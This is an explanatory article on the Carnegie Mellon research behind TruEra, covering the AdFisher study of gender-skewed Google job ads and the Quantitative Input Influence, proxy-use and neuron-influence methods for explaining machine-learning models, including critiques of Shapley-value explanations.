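# The founding of TruEra and its roots in accountability research at Carnegie Mellon

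## Where did TruEra begin, and what did the AdFisher ad studies find?

TruEra sold software for explaining and testing machine-learning models. Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Will Uppington founded the company in early 2019 under the name AILens. Datta was a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), where he directed a research group on making automated systems accountable. Sen was a doctoral student in computer science in that group. Uppington became the company's chief executive.

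In this field, a model is a program that has learned from data how to turn information about a case into a prediction or decision. A classifier is a model that sorts cases into groups. A feature is one item of input, such as age or income. A researcher with black-box access can choose a system's inputs and see its outputs but cannot see how it works inside. Explainability covers methods for working out which factors produced an output. Datta's group used "accountability" for the wider aim of being able to detect that a system violates privacy or fairness and to explain why.

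### The Accountable Systems Lab

The group's Carnegie Mellon University web page, *Accountable Systems Lab*, describes its mission as making complex real-world systems accountable for their behaviour, especially in privacy, fairness and security. People can oversee such a system from inside, with access to the source code, or from outside, seeing only what a user sees. In the lecture slides *Privacy through Accountability*, Datta presents one project of each kind.

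For the inside project, Sen worked with Datta and a team of Microsoft researchers on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Privacy staff wrote the company's data-use rules in a small formal language called Legalease. A rule could, for example, bar the use of full internet addresses for advertising but make an exception for detecting abuse. A second tool, Grok, traced which data flowed into which program, and a checker compared those flows with the rules. Bing ran about 77,000 data-processing jobs a day, far too many to audit by hand, and the analysis took around half an hour. The outside project was a study of Google's ads.

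In 2017 Datta began leading a $3 million project funded by the US government's National Science Foundation (NSF). Palepu (2017), in *Researchers Consider Ways To Add Fairness in Automated Systems*, reports that Datta wanted to automatically explain why a system behaves in a way that harms privacy or fairness, and to use the explanation to repair it. The project's abstract, CPS-VO's *Accountable Information Use*, gives its term as June 2017 to May 2022 and its fields as online advertising, healthcare and criminal justice. It also describes auditing in stages. An auditor who detects a possible violation but cannot explain it, as happened in the Google study, gets deeper access to the system.

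### How AdFisher worked

Google's Ad Settings page showed users the interests and demographic details that Google had inferred about them, and let them edit both. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015) tested how well the page matched the ads that people received. Amit Datta, then a doctoral student at CMU, wrote the paper with Michael Carl Tschantz, a former student of the lab who was then at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, and Anupam Datta, the only TruEra founder among the three.

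They built a tool, AdFisher, to run the experiments. It opens fresh copies of the Firefox browser, called agents, with no history or cookies, to stand in for new users. AdFisher randomly assigns the agents to two groups and gives each group a different treatment. In the gender experiment, one group set its gender to female on the Ad Settings page and the other set it to male. Every agent then visited the same 100 employment websites, went to a news site and recorded the text ads that Google served there.

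The researchers' equipment could run only ten agents at once, and ads change from day to day, so an agent run on Monday is a poor comparison for one run on Thursday. AdFisher therefore runs agents in blocks of ten and compares them only with others in the same block. A hundred blocks give a thousand agents without confusing the effect of gender with the effect of the date.

AdFisher uses a classifier to find which ads differ between groups, so the researchers did not decide beforehand which ads to count. Latanya Sweeney had earlier found that searches for names associated with African Americans produced more ads suggestive of an arrest record, but knowing to look for arrest took considerable human insight. For each agent, AdFisher's classifier receives the number of times each ad appeared, with ads identified by title and web address. It learns a weight for each ad, adds up the weighted counts,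 and predicts one group if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. AdFisher trains the classifier on the first 90% of the data and tests it on the last 10%. If gender made no difference to the ads, its predictions should be right about half the time.

A score above half could still be luck, so the permutation test measures how likely such a result would be by chance alone. *Information Flow Experiments on Personalized Ads and Ad Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta's slides on the study, gives a small example. Ten agents visit web pages, and five of the agents visit pages about cars. The car group then receives 132 car-related ads and the other group 13, a difference of 119. If the treatment had no effect, the group labels are arbitrary, and each of the 252 ways to divide the ten agents into two groups of five was equally likely. Only the actual division gives a difference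 as large as 119. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the treatment has no effect, is therefore 1/252, or about 0.004. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

In general form the calculation is

$$p = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} I[s(y) \le s(a(y))]$$

where *y* is the set of observations, *s* is the score (for AdFisher, the number of agents that the classifier sorts correctly), *A* is the set of relabellings that keep every agent inside its own block, and *I* is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. With ten test blocks there are about 10²⁴ ways to divide the agents, so AdFisher samples a million of them and reports a cautious upper bound.

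The permutation test is appealing because it assumes little. Many earlier analyses treated ads as independent of one another, but all the agents draw on the same pool of ads and the same advertisers' budgets, so an ad shown to one browser may affect what another gets. The test remains valid even when ads affect one another in this way.

### What the experiments found

Datta and colleagues ran the main gender experiment in May 2014, using 1,000 agents to collect ads from the *Times of India* website. They trained a classifier on 900 agents, and it sorted the remaining 100 with 93% accuracy. After correction for the five gender experiments they ran, the p-value was below 0.00005. The uncorrected p-value was 0.0000053, which is the upper bound when no sampled relabelling matches the real score, so none of the million relabellings can have matched it.

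The two ads that most strongly marked an agent as male both came from one career-coaching service, the Barrett Group, and promoted executive jobs at "$200k+". Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. A single ad accounted for nearly all of these impressions, reaching 402 of the 500 male agents and 60 of the 500 female ones. The ads that most strongly marked an agent as female were for a general job-listing service and a seller of Toyota parts, and both appeared in small numbers. The third-strongest male marker was an ad for becoming a youth counsellor, which has no obvious explanation based on pay. It appeared 310 times to male agents and never to female ones.

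The other four gender experiments found no significant difference.

| Month (2014) | Sites visited first | Ads collected from | Test accuracy | p-value before correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Employment | *Times of India* | 93% | 0.0000053 |
| May | None | *Times of India* | 48% | 0.77 |
| July | Employment | *Times of India* | 55% | 0.20 |
| July | Employment | *Guardian* | 57% | 0.12 |
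| July | Employment and the ten top US sites | *Times of India* | 56% | 0.14 |

The July repeat on the *Times of India* used the same set-up as the May experiment, but the coaching ads appeared only 48 times, down from 2,170. All 48 went to male agents, which fits the May pattern, but they were too few for the difference to be statistically significant. The May result is hard to attribute to chance, because its p-value was very small even after correction. It seems to reflect one advertiser's campaign during one month.

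The substance-abuse experiment gave a more robust result. In it, 500 agents visited the top 100 websites on the subject while 500 others did nothing. The visitors then saw ads for a rehabilitation centre, Watershed Rehab, 3,309 times according to the paper's text (the figures in its table add up to 3,409), and the idle group never saw one. Google's ads had responded to a sensitive part of the browsing history, yet the Ad Settings page, which was supposed to inform users, stayed empty for every visitor. Three variations on the experiment, one of them on the *Guardian*, also gave significant results.

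The centre's own site was among the 100, so the likely reason is remarketing, which means showing people ads for a website they have already visited. In a similar experiment with disability websites, the visitors saw 1,076 ads for mobility equipment and the others saw none. The settings did change in that experiment, though not to anything directly about disability.

Ad Settings did give users some control. In one experiment, both groups visited a dating website, and then one group deleted the dating interest from its settings. An ad titled "Are You Single?" then appeared 2,433 times to agents that kept the interest and 78 times to those that removed it. A July repeat was inconclusive. A smaller July test counted ads with words such as "dating" and "romance" and found a barely statistically significant fall from 109 to 34 after deletion. Two tests of the same kind on weight loss showed no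 significant fall.

Altogether the authors ran 21 experiments with 17,370 agents, which collected more than 600,000 ads. They put the cost to advertisers at about $400.

### What the gender result does not support

Datta and colleagues called the skew discrimination, in the neutral sense that a protected attribute changed the treatment. They personally thought it unjust too, but held that no experiment could prove that. They did not claim that the differences were typical of what real users experienced, and the agents all ran from one internet address in Pittsburgh. They also did not claim that anyone had broken a law, and Google's policies allowed advertisers to target by gender. They could not say whether Google, the advertiser or some interaction among several parties had produced the skew.

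Later summaries tend to drop these limits. Palepu, writing for the university, says that significantly fewer women than men saw the ads, but the study tested browsers with a gender setting, not people. A photo caption in *Decision systems that respect privacy, fairness* (2017) credits Datta's lab with a tool that found evidence of "Google Advertising's gender bias", blaming Google, which the researchers had declined to do. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, also cites the finding in one line without qualification, whereas *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) repeats the researchers' statement that they could not determine the cause. Describing the finding as "extensive" gender bias, whether in telling the company's story or elsewhere, goes well beyond the evidence, which concerned a pair of ads for one coaching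 service in May 2014.

### Looking for the cause

Random assignment established that the gender setting changed the ads, but the researchers could not determine why. They controlled only the user's side of the system and could not see advertisers' instructions, rival bids or the past clicks of millions of real people.

Journalists asked Google and the Barrett Group about the ads. According to the project's Carnegie Mellon University web page, *Discrimination and Opacity in Online Behavioral Advertising*, Google gave the researchers no official response but told a Pittsburgh newspaper that women may have seen a greater variety of ads because advertisers generally target women more. The Barrett Group's president was not sure what had happened. The company generally sought people over 45 with executive experience and earnings above $100,000, and he thought some of these preferences might have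 pushed Google's algorithms towards men.

Amit Datta, Anupam Datta and Tschantz returned to the question with Jael Makagon and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley. Their paper, *Discrimination in Online Advertising* (2018), set out the possible causes of the skew. Google might have programmed it. The Barrett Group might have targeted men, or traits more common among men. Other advertisers might have bid more to reach women, so that a coaching service bidding equally for everyone won mostly slots shown to men. Or Google's system might have learned that men were more likely to click on such an ad and shown it to them more often, since Google earns more from pay-per-click ads when more people click.

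The Barrett Group's stated criteria would favour men in the general population, where more executives and high earners are men. But the simulated users in the original experiment had all behaved identically, so Google had no basis for guessing that some were older or richer than others. If a link between gender and income caused the difference in ads, Google's system must have learned that link from real people and then applied it to browsers that differed only in their gender setting.

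The researchers also posed as advertisers in late 2017, and Google's platform let them target job and housing ads by gender. One housing ad, which they targeted by interests as a proxy for gender, drew more than 23,000 views in about a day, 75% of them from men. The Barrett Group may therefore have targeted its ads by gender deliberately, but this test doesn't show that it did.

Legal liability can depend on who steered the ads. US employment law restricts discriminatory advertising by employers, employment agencies and a few similar bodies, and Datta and colleagues thought it was unlikely to apply to either Google or a coaching service. Housing law is broader. They argued that under it, a platform could lose its usual immunity for other people's content if it steered ads towards or away from a protected group without the advertiser's instruction.

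Nobody can now repeat the 2014 experiment as it stood. AdFisher's agents were new browsers without accounts, and after the study Google stopped letting people view or edit their demographics and interests on the Ad Settings page without signing in. Carnegie Mellon University notes that this made similar experiments harder. My Ad Center has since replaced the page for account holders, though people who were not signed in could at first still control their preferences in Ad Settings, according to Google's *Your ads, your choice*. Google's *Get started with My Ad Center* describes controls for customising ads and switching off personalisation, and its *Choose the ad experience that's right for you* adds an option to limit ads on sensitive topics.

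Later auditors bought ads themselves, running two at the same time with the same neutral targeting and comparing who received each. Because the auditor is the advertiser, this method rules out biased targeting and leaves the platform and its market as possible causes of any skew. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) used a version of it in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*. They found that Facebook's delivery of job ads was skewed by gender in ways that differences in qualifications could not justify, but found no such skew on LinkedIn.

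Meta, Facebook's owner, agreed in a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice to correct the delivery of housing ads, and extended the correction to job and credit ads. Its system adjusts bids while an ad is running so that the audience more closely matches the mix of people eligible to see it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, bought the same ads with and without the correction. The correction reduced the skew but raised the advertiser's cost per person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people.

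Researchers still cannot determine the cause on Google's own network. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) studied a US state agency's search ads for small-business support over 31 weeks of 2024. The agency ran two campaigns with the same settings except for their goal: one sought the most clicks, and the other sought further activity on the agency's website. Among users with a Google gender label, those labelled male received 55% of the views in the first campaign and 48.6% in the second. Men clicked more often in the first campaign, which would explain the skew if Google's system was optimising for clicks, one of the possible explanations from 2018. Corpus and Koenecke offer this only as a hypothesis because they could not observe the bidding process either.

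European equality bodies have ruled against Meta over job ads. Dotto (2025) reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that a Dutch ruling in February 2025 found that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it. Reuters reports in *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) that the French watchdog found indirect sex discrimination that October and that Meta rejected the ruling.

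The Dutch case also produced evidence that outside audits had not. Berty Bannor, a lawyer for the women's rights group behind the complaint, said that Meta acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm used gender, among other data, to decide who saw which ad. Bannor gave this account in an October 2026 interview with the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*). An auditor who can feed a model any input can learn whether it uses gender without a hearing, and Datta and Sen developed Quantitative Input Influence for models that allow this access.

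## How does Quantitative Input Influence explain a decision?

A moving company's hiring model might receive each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights. Men tend to lift more, so both inputs correlate with who gets the job, and correlation cannot show which of them the model uses. The difference matters because US law may let an employer defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity. Datta, Sen and Yair Zick, a Carnegie Mellon colleague who worked on game theory, used this example in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016) to introduce a way of testing the model directly.

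"Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence" gives the example of a hiring model that approves 20% of women. When an analyst gives every woman a random value for gender and runs the model again, the number approved does not change. When the analyst randomizes lifting ability instead, women's hiring goes up by 20%. The model therefore uses lifting ability and ignores gender, even though women do badly under it. The test needs black-box access and a dataset of the people the model is used on, which is far more than the AdFisher team had with Google.

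### The definition

Quantitative Input Influence (QII) measures how much some property of the model's behaviour changes when an input takes a random value:

$$\iota(i) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-i}U_i)$$

Here *X* is the real data, and *X₋ᵢUᵢ* is the same data with only input *i* redrawn at random. The new values follow the input's own distribution, so if 40% of the records are of women, about 40% of the redrawn values are "female". Redrawing breaks the link between this input and the others, so a change in *Q* must come from this input.

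*Q* is the quantity of interest, which is what the analyst wants to explain. It can be one person's outcome, such as the probability that the model approves a particular applicant. In a variant, the analyst measures how likely a redraw is to change the result the person actually received. Averaging this likelihood over everyone gives an input's overall importance. *Q* can also be a group's outcome, such as the share of women approved, or the gap between two groups' approval rates. US employment practice often uses the ratio of the two rates, with a threshold of 80%, but Datta and colleagues used the difference because ratios become unstable when a model approves few people.

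### From single inputs to the Shapley value

Redrawing one input often leaves the decision unchanged. For example, if a model approves only people who are old and have a high income, changing either input alone won't get a young person with a low income approved, but it would be misleading to conclude that neither input matters. Similarly, among 19,537 people in US census data, more than half had no single input with any influence on their result.

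Datta and colleagues therefore also redrew inputs in sets. They took the new values for a set jointly, as if copying them all from one random person, which preserves the links among those inputs. An input's marginal influence is the difference it makes when it joins a set that the analyst is already redrawing. That difference depends on the set, so the scores need averaging, and for this the researchers turned to the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members, and political scientists have used it to measure voting power. It adds the inputs one at a time, records what each contributes on arrival, and averages over every possible order:

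$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma}\left[v(P_i(\sigma)\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i(\sigma))\right]$$

In this formula, *n* is the number of inputs, *σ* is an order of the inputs, *Pᵢ(σ)* is the set of inputs that come before *i* in that order, and *v(S)* is the influence of redrawing the set *S*.

In the age and income model, suppose that half of people are old, half have a high income, and the two are independent. Let *v(S)* be the chance that redrawing *S* changes the person's result. For the young person on a low income, *v* is 0 for age or income alone. Redrawing both leads to approval with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If age comes first, it adds 0 and income then adds 1/4. If income comes first, the contributions swap. Averaged over the two orders, each input contributes 1/8.

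An old person on a low income gets different scores. Redrawing income alone changes the result half the time, redrawing age alone never does, and redrawing both does a quarter of the time. The score for income is (1/2 + 1/4)/2 = 3/8, and the score for age is (0 − 1/4)/2 = −1/8. Age has a negative score because this person's age counted in favour of approval, so redrawing it makes a rejection more likely to stand.

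Mathematicians justify the Shapley value by listing properties, or axioms, that a fair rule should have.

- **Symmetry:** two inputs that make the same difference to every set get the same score.
- **Dummy:** an input that never makes a difference gets zero.
- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the influence of redrawing everything, which is 1/4 for both people above.
- **Additivity:** if an analyst adds two problems together, each input's scores add too.

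Shapley proved that only his rule satisfies all four conditions. Datta and colleagues thought additivity made little sense for influence, so they relied on a later proof by H. P. Young that needs only symmetry, efficiency and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that an input's score can't fall if its contribution to every set stays the same or grows.

### Experiments on income and arrests

The researchers trained models on two public datasets. One, known as *adult*, comes from the US census and records whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. The other comes from a long-running survey of Americans born between 1980 and 1984. Models trained on it used age, gender, race, region, smoking and drug use to predict whether a person had a history of arrests. Both applications were hypothetical. The researchers trained four kinds of model on each dataset, once with gender as an input and once without.

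| Data | Model | Correlation of outcome with gender: gender included → removed | Influence of gender: included → removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Logistic regression | 0.218 → 0.215 | 0.036 → 0 |
| Income | Kernel SVM | 0.220 → 0.218 | 0.044 → 0 |
| Income | Decision tree | 0.213 → 0.215 | 0.023 → 0 |
| Income | Forest of trees | 0.218 → 0.215 | 0.012 → 0 |
| Arrests | Logistic regression | 0.265 → 0.253 | 0.135 → 0 |
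| Arrests | Kernel SVM | 0.247 → 0.260 | 0.149 → 0 |
| Arrests | Decision tree | 0.262 → 0.257 | 0.116 → 0 |
| Arrests | Forest of trees | 0.262 → 0.259 | 0.109 → 0 |

Removing gender from the inputs barely changes a model's correlation with gender, and in two cases the correlation rises. Gender's influence is then zero by definition, since a model cannot respond to an input it never receives. On the income data, the four models that do receive gender have almost the same correlation with it, but its influence is nearly four times as large in the kernel SVM as in the forest.

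Marital status had the most influence on individual outcomes in the income model, and drug history had the most in the arrests model. Redrawing marital status narrowed the income model's gap between men and women by about 9 percentage points, compared with 7 for redrawing sex itself, so marital status was acting as a proxy for sex. In the arrests model, redrawing drug history widened the gap between racial groups by 8 points, so the model's use of drug history made the groups' outcomes more equal, even though drug history correlates with race.

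The method can also produce a report for one person. "Mr. X" in the income data is a 23-year-old who has never married, left school in the 11th grade and was born in Vietnam. The model predicts a low income for him despite his capital gains of $14,344. Only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 have low incomes. According to his Shapley scores, marital status, relationship (his position in the household) and education influenced the result most, not ethnicity or country of origin, as he might suspect. "Mr. Z", a Black man born in 1984, has no history of drug use or smoking, but the other model still predicts an arrest record. Race, age and gender influenced that prediction most.

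The income data has thirteen inputs, which can be ordered in more than six billion ways, so the program estimates the scores from random samples. On a computer with 4 GB of memory, an individual's Shapley report took about 7 to 9 seconds for three of the models. It took about 42 minutes for the kernel SVM, which performs many distance calculations for each prediction.

Publishing QII scores could reveal something about the people in the dataset. Datta and colleagues showed that differential privacy could prevent this by adding enough random noise to hide any one person's record. Most QII measures hardly change when one record does, so they need little noise. Measures of the gap between groups need more when one group is small, so a private audit of disparity works least well for small minorities. For the 271 people whose race the census data list as "other", the noise exceeded the researchers'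 threshold for a useful result 13% of the time.

### Impossible people and proxies

Redrawing an input at random can create records of people who could not exist. The relationship field in the income data includes "husband", so redrawing gender produces women listed as husbands. No such records appeared in the model's training data, so its output for them may reveal little about how it classifies real people. Marital status and relationship also overlap, yet redrawing relationship widened the gap between men and women by as much as redrawing marital status narrowed it. Contradictory records, such as husbands who have never married, may partly explain these opposite effects.

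Zick later acknowledged the problem. *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick, 2019) lists heavy computation and the need to query a model on cases outside the data as QII's "two major drawbacks". It gives the example of querying a medical model about pregnant men. The measure it proposes uses only existing cases and never queries the model, but it works poorly where similar cases are scarce.

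A dishonest developer could exploit the gap between real and invented cases. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, cite an attack by Dylan Slack and others on SHAP, a widely used explanation tool. Slack's team built models that discriminated against real people but not on the artificial cases that the tool generated, so the explanations looked fair. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows mathematically that if two inputs are always equal in real data, a developer can choose the model's behaviour on unequal pairs to produce almost any explanation. An auditor who uses QII therefore needs some assurance that the developer has not tailored the model to the audit.

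The 2016 definition of QII redraws a set of inputs jointly. Two critiques, by Kumar and colleagues and by Sundararajan and Najmi (*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, 2019), describe it as redrawing every input separately, which makes it look worse than it is. In Sundararajan and Najmi's own example, two inputs are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, and the model multiplies them. Redrawing them together gives an average output of 1/2, while redrawing them separately gives 1/4, because half of the resulting pairs never occur in the data. Joint redrawing avoids impossible combinations within the set, but the redrawn values can still be impossible in combination with the inputs that stay fixed. Separate redrawing may appeal to users, however. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts rated it the clearest of several variants, although it creates more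 impossible cases.

A model's decisions can also correlate with gender even when gender has a score of zero. The moving company's model ignores gender but still rejects most women, because lifting ability acts as a proxy for it. Datta and colleagues said that removing protected attributes does not prevent discrimination, and they proposed using the gap measure to find proxies. The measure can flag an input such as marital status, but a proxy that a model builds internally from several inputs is harder to find. More generally, according to *Null importance* (2026), the meaning of a Shapley score of zero depends entirely on the function *v* that the analyst chose.

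### Intervening or conditioning

Conditioning avoids testing a model on unrealistic combinations of inputs. To see what the model would predict without a person's income, an analyst can average its predictions over the incomes of people who match the person's other inputs, instead of over everyone's incomes. However, this method can attribute influence to inputs that the model ignores.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates this with two yes/no inputs that are always equal and a model that outputs the first and ignores the second. Suppose both inputs are 1 for one person. The average output over everyone is 1/2. Learning that the second input is 1 reveals that the first is also 1, which raises the expected output to 1. The second input therefore adds 1/2 if it is considered first and nothing if it is considered last, and its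 Shapley value is the average, 1/4. QII intervenes on the inputs instead and gives the second input 0. Janzing and colleagues argue that 0 is correct because the question is about the program, whose inputs cause its output regardless of what causes what in the outside world. They say the 2016 QII paper contains all their ideas "at least implicitly".

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in practice. Their diabetes model used three of its ten inputs, but conditioning gave scores to the other seven. In a fairness audit, a protected attribute that a model ignored could look influential. Sundararajan and Najmi also objected that the axioms single out one rule only after the analyst has chosen *v*, so there are many Shapley values and the claim of uniqueness means little. They preferred to replace inputs with values from a fixed comparison case, an option the QII paper had already listed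 for explaining why two people got different results.

Some defend giving credit to unused inputs because it can expose a proxy, as when a lender uses neighbourhood in place of race. But Kumar and colleagues see problems with both intervening and conditioning. Intervening depends on the model's outputs for unrealistic cases, and conditioning requires the analyst to estimate how all the inputs relate to one another. Conditional scores can also change when someone adds an exact copy of an input, even if the model's predictions stay the same, so two fairness audits of what is effectively one model could reach different results.

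Recent work mostly treats the two methods as answering different questions. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes the choice as being true to the model or being true to the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the methods agree only when inputs are independent, and recommends that every paper state which version it computes. *RelShap* (2026) compares both with a third approach, which carries a change in one input through to the inputs it affects but requires the analyst to supply a causal map of the inputs. Intervention is the right test of whether the moving company's model uses gender, but it cannot establish whether women are disadvantaged in some other way.

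Some objections apply whichever method the analyst chooses. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies independent inputs, each with an average of zero. Every input gets an equal share of the credit, whatever its value. A positive score also doesn't show people how to improve their result. In another of their examples, a person's only input has a score of +2, but it is already at its best possible value, and any increase would lower the result. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for some yes/no functions, inputs that appear in no minimal explanation of a result can outrank inputs that do. These cases are a reason to treat a ranking like Mr. X's as a lead to investigate, and to test any proposed remedy by running the model on the changed inputs.

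### What was new in 2016

QII grew out of *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (2015), an earlier paper from the same university by Amit Datta of the AdFisher study, Anupam Datta, Ariel Procaccia and Zick. Their measure counts how often two cases that differ in only one input have different outcomes. They proved that in their setting, additivity, symmetry and the dummy property would together force every score to zero, so they replaced additivity with another axiom. When every input has two values and the data include every combination, their measure matches the Banzhaf index, a relative of the Shapley value that gives all sets equal weight. Real datasets seldom contain pairs of cases that differ in only one input. Sliwinski and colleagues found none in a set of 12,156 face images, so the measure gave every pixel a score of zero. QII removed this limitation by querying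 the model on new cases.

Researchers used Shapley values to explain predictions before QII. In 2009, Erik Štrumbelj, Igor Kononenko and a colleague published a method that retrained the model on every subset of inputs. Their later versions did not need retraining. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), their 2010 paper already averaged over the joint distribution of the missing inputs, as QII does when it redraws a set of inputs. The 2016 QII paper does not cite this work. Its contribution was to extend the approach from single predictions to groups and the gaps between them, and to add a causal account of what the scores mean and a way to protect privacy.

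SHAP followed a year later. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented it as a common framework for six existing methods, including QII. They called QII "a broader framework that addresses more than feature attributions" and said that its sampling method, though developed independently, was nearly identical to Štrumbelj and Kononenko's. They defined SHAP by conditioning, but their general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, assumes that inputs are independent and so in practice intervenes much as QII does. Kernel SHAP needs fewer runs of the model for similar accuracy.

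QII suits inputs that mean something on their own, such as age or occupation. Individual inputs in images and speech have no such clear meaning, and Datta, Sen and Zick left those cases to future work.

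## How did the researchers look inside models?

QII scores are of little use for images and sound. The same pixel, for example, shows something different in every photograph.

Sen's doctoral thesis, *Influence-directed Explanations for Machine Learning* (2018), divides the task of explaining a model into identifying which factors influenced the outcome and determining what those factors mean. The meaning is obvious for an input such as age, but less obvious for a factor the model has learned. Sen studied such learned factors in models that infer information not in their inputs and in networks that recognize images.

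### Proxy use

In 2012 the US retailer Target was criticized for using customers' purchases to predict which of them were pregnant, then marketing baby products to them. A model can do the same without anyone intending it, if some step in its calculations picks out pregnant customers. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues called this proxy use in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017). It occurs when a component of a model is closely associated with a protected attribute and also influences the output.

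Testing a program from outside can miss that it uses purchases to identify pregnant customers. Suppose that pregnant customers buy prenatal vitamins or scent-free lotion, while others buy alcohol or camping gear. One retailer advertises baby products to buyers of vitamins or alcohol, a choice unrelated to pregnancy. A second retailer targets buyers of vitamins or lotion, but disguises this by also advertising to people who are not pregnant and rarely look at ads. In both cases, an auditor who compares the ads with customers' pregnancy status finds no association. The auditor has to read the program to discover that the second retailer is identifying pregnant customers.

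Datta and colleagues measured association as

$$d(X,Z) = 1 - \frac{H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)}{H(X,Z)}$$

where *X* is the component's result and *Z* is the protected attribute. *H(X|Z)* is the uncertainty that remains about *X* once *Z* is known, and *H(X,Z)* is the uncertainty about the two together. The measure is 0 if they are independent and 1 if each determines the other. It works in both directions for a practical reason: a model's inputs, taken together, can usually predict almost any attribute, so a one-way test would condemn nearly every model. For influence, the researchers applied QII to the component's result, as if it were an input.

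The researchers tested the method on the census income data, imagining a financial company that wanted to find high earners without using marital status. They left marital status out of the training data, but the model used the relationship field, which contains much the same information. When they removed that field too and retrained the model, it used a new proxy that combined age (31 or under), sex and capital losses (no more than $1,882.50). Deleting all three inputs could have made the model less accurate, so the researchers wrote a repair program that replaces a small part of the model with a constant, choosing the part whose replacement reduces accuracy the least.

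The repair does not always remove the proxy. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) repaired a similar model with gender as the protected attribute. The program replaced a later test on education and kept the relationship test, which then had much less influence.

A person still has to decide which proxies are unacceptable. In a model that predicted poor school grades, for example, low study time was a proxy for alcohol use, but Datta and colleagues considered study time a legitimate factor.

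They also proved a limit on any definition of proxy use that looks only at which outputs a model gives for which inputs. No such definition can meet four reasonable conditions at once:

- Direct use of the protected attribute counts.
- Swapping the attribute for a perfect predictor of it still counts.
- Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- A model whose inputs are all unrelated to the attribute is in the clear.

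The researchers' definition depends on how the program is written, so two programs that always give the same answers can get different verdicts. A dishonest developer could rewrite a program to hide a proxy, but the researchers assumed the developer was honest.

When the researchers planted a proxy for alcohol use at random places in a decision tree, their detection program found it every time. The program checks every component, which is practical for a decision tree. But even in a simple weighted sum, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of terms, and the program could miss a proxy spread thinly over many parts. The researchers needed a different method for neural networks.

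### Measuring a neuron's influence

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the numbers in earlier layers. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), Leino, Sen and colleagues, including Datta and Matt Fredrikson, proposed finding the neurons that most influence some behaviour and then working out what those neurons respond to.

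The analyst first chooses a slice, which cuts the network in two at some layer. The part before the cut, *h*, turns an input *x* into a list of activations *z*, and the part after it, *g*, turns the activations into an output. The quantity of interest, a term carried over from QII, could be the network's score for "pelican", or its score for one label minus its score for another. The distribution of interest is the collection of inputs that the explanation should cover, such as one photograph, all photographs of pelicans or the whole dataset. The influence of neuron *j* is then

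$$\chi_j = \int \left.\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\right|_{h(x)} P(x)\,dx$$

The partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes when neuron *j*'s activation changes slightly and the others in its layer stay fixed. The integral averages this rate over the distribution of interest, *P*.

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations *a* and *b*, and the output is *g* = 3*a* − *b*². The derivative with respect to *a* is always 3, so the influence of *a* is 3. The derivative with respect to *b* is −2*b*, which is −2 for an image where *b* is 1 and −6 for an image where *b* is 3. The influence of *b* over these two images is the average, −4.

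If the distribution is a single image, there is nothing to average, so the measure is the ordinary gradient. The analyst can also average over scaled copies of one image, from black to full brightness. If *b* rises steadily from 0 to 3 across these copies, its influence is −3. This averaging is close to Integrated Gradients, a method for scoring inputs that Sundararajan and two colleagues published in 2017. Integrated Gradients also multiplies the average by the change in the input. Multiplying −3 by the change in *b*, which is 3, would give −9, exactly how much *b* changed the output.

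Leino and colleagues justified their measure with axioms, as the QII researchers had done. Three axioms concern inputs. First, in a linear model, an input's influence must equal its coefficient. Second, influence must depend only on how the model behaves on inputs in the chosen distribution. This addresses a weakness of QII, which can query a model about people who could not exist. Third, if the chosen distribution is a mixture of others, the influence must be the matching weighted average of the influences under each. Only the average derivative satisfies all three. Two more axioms extend the result to neurons. A neuron's influence must not depend on how the analyst divides the rest of the network, and a neuron that exactly reproduces an input must have the same influence as that input.

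### Sports cars, chainsaws and pelicans

The researchers tested the method on VGG16, an image-recognition network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. In one demonstration, they asked why the network labelled certain cars "sports car" and not "convertible". The quantity of interest was the difference between the two scores. They found the most influential group of neurons in a middle layer, measured which pixels influenced that group, and brightened those pixels in the photographs. The car's roof stood out in most of them. When they used the "sports car" score alone on one of the photographs, the wheel and side of the car stood out instead, which are features of any car. The pictures are persuasive, but there are only a handful, and readers have to judge by eye what each one shows.

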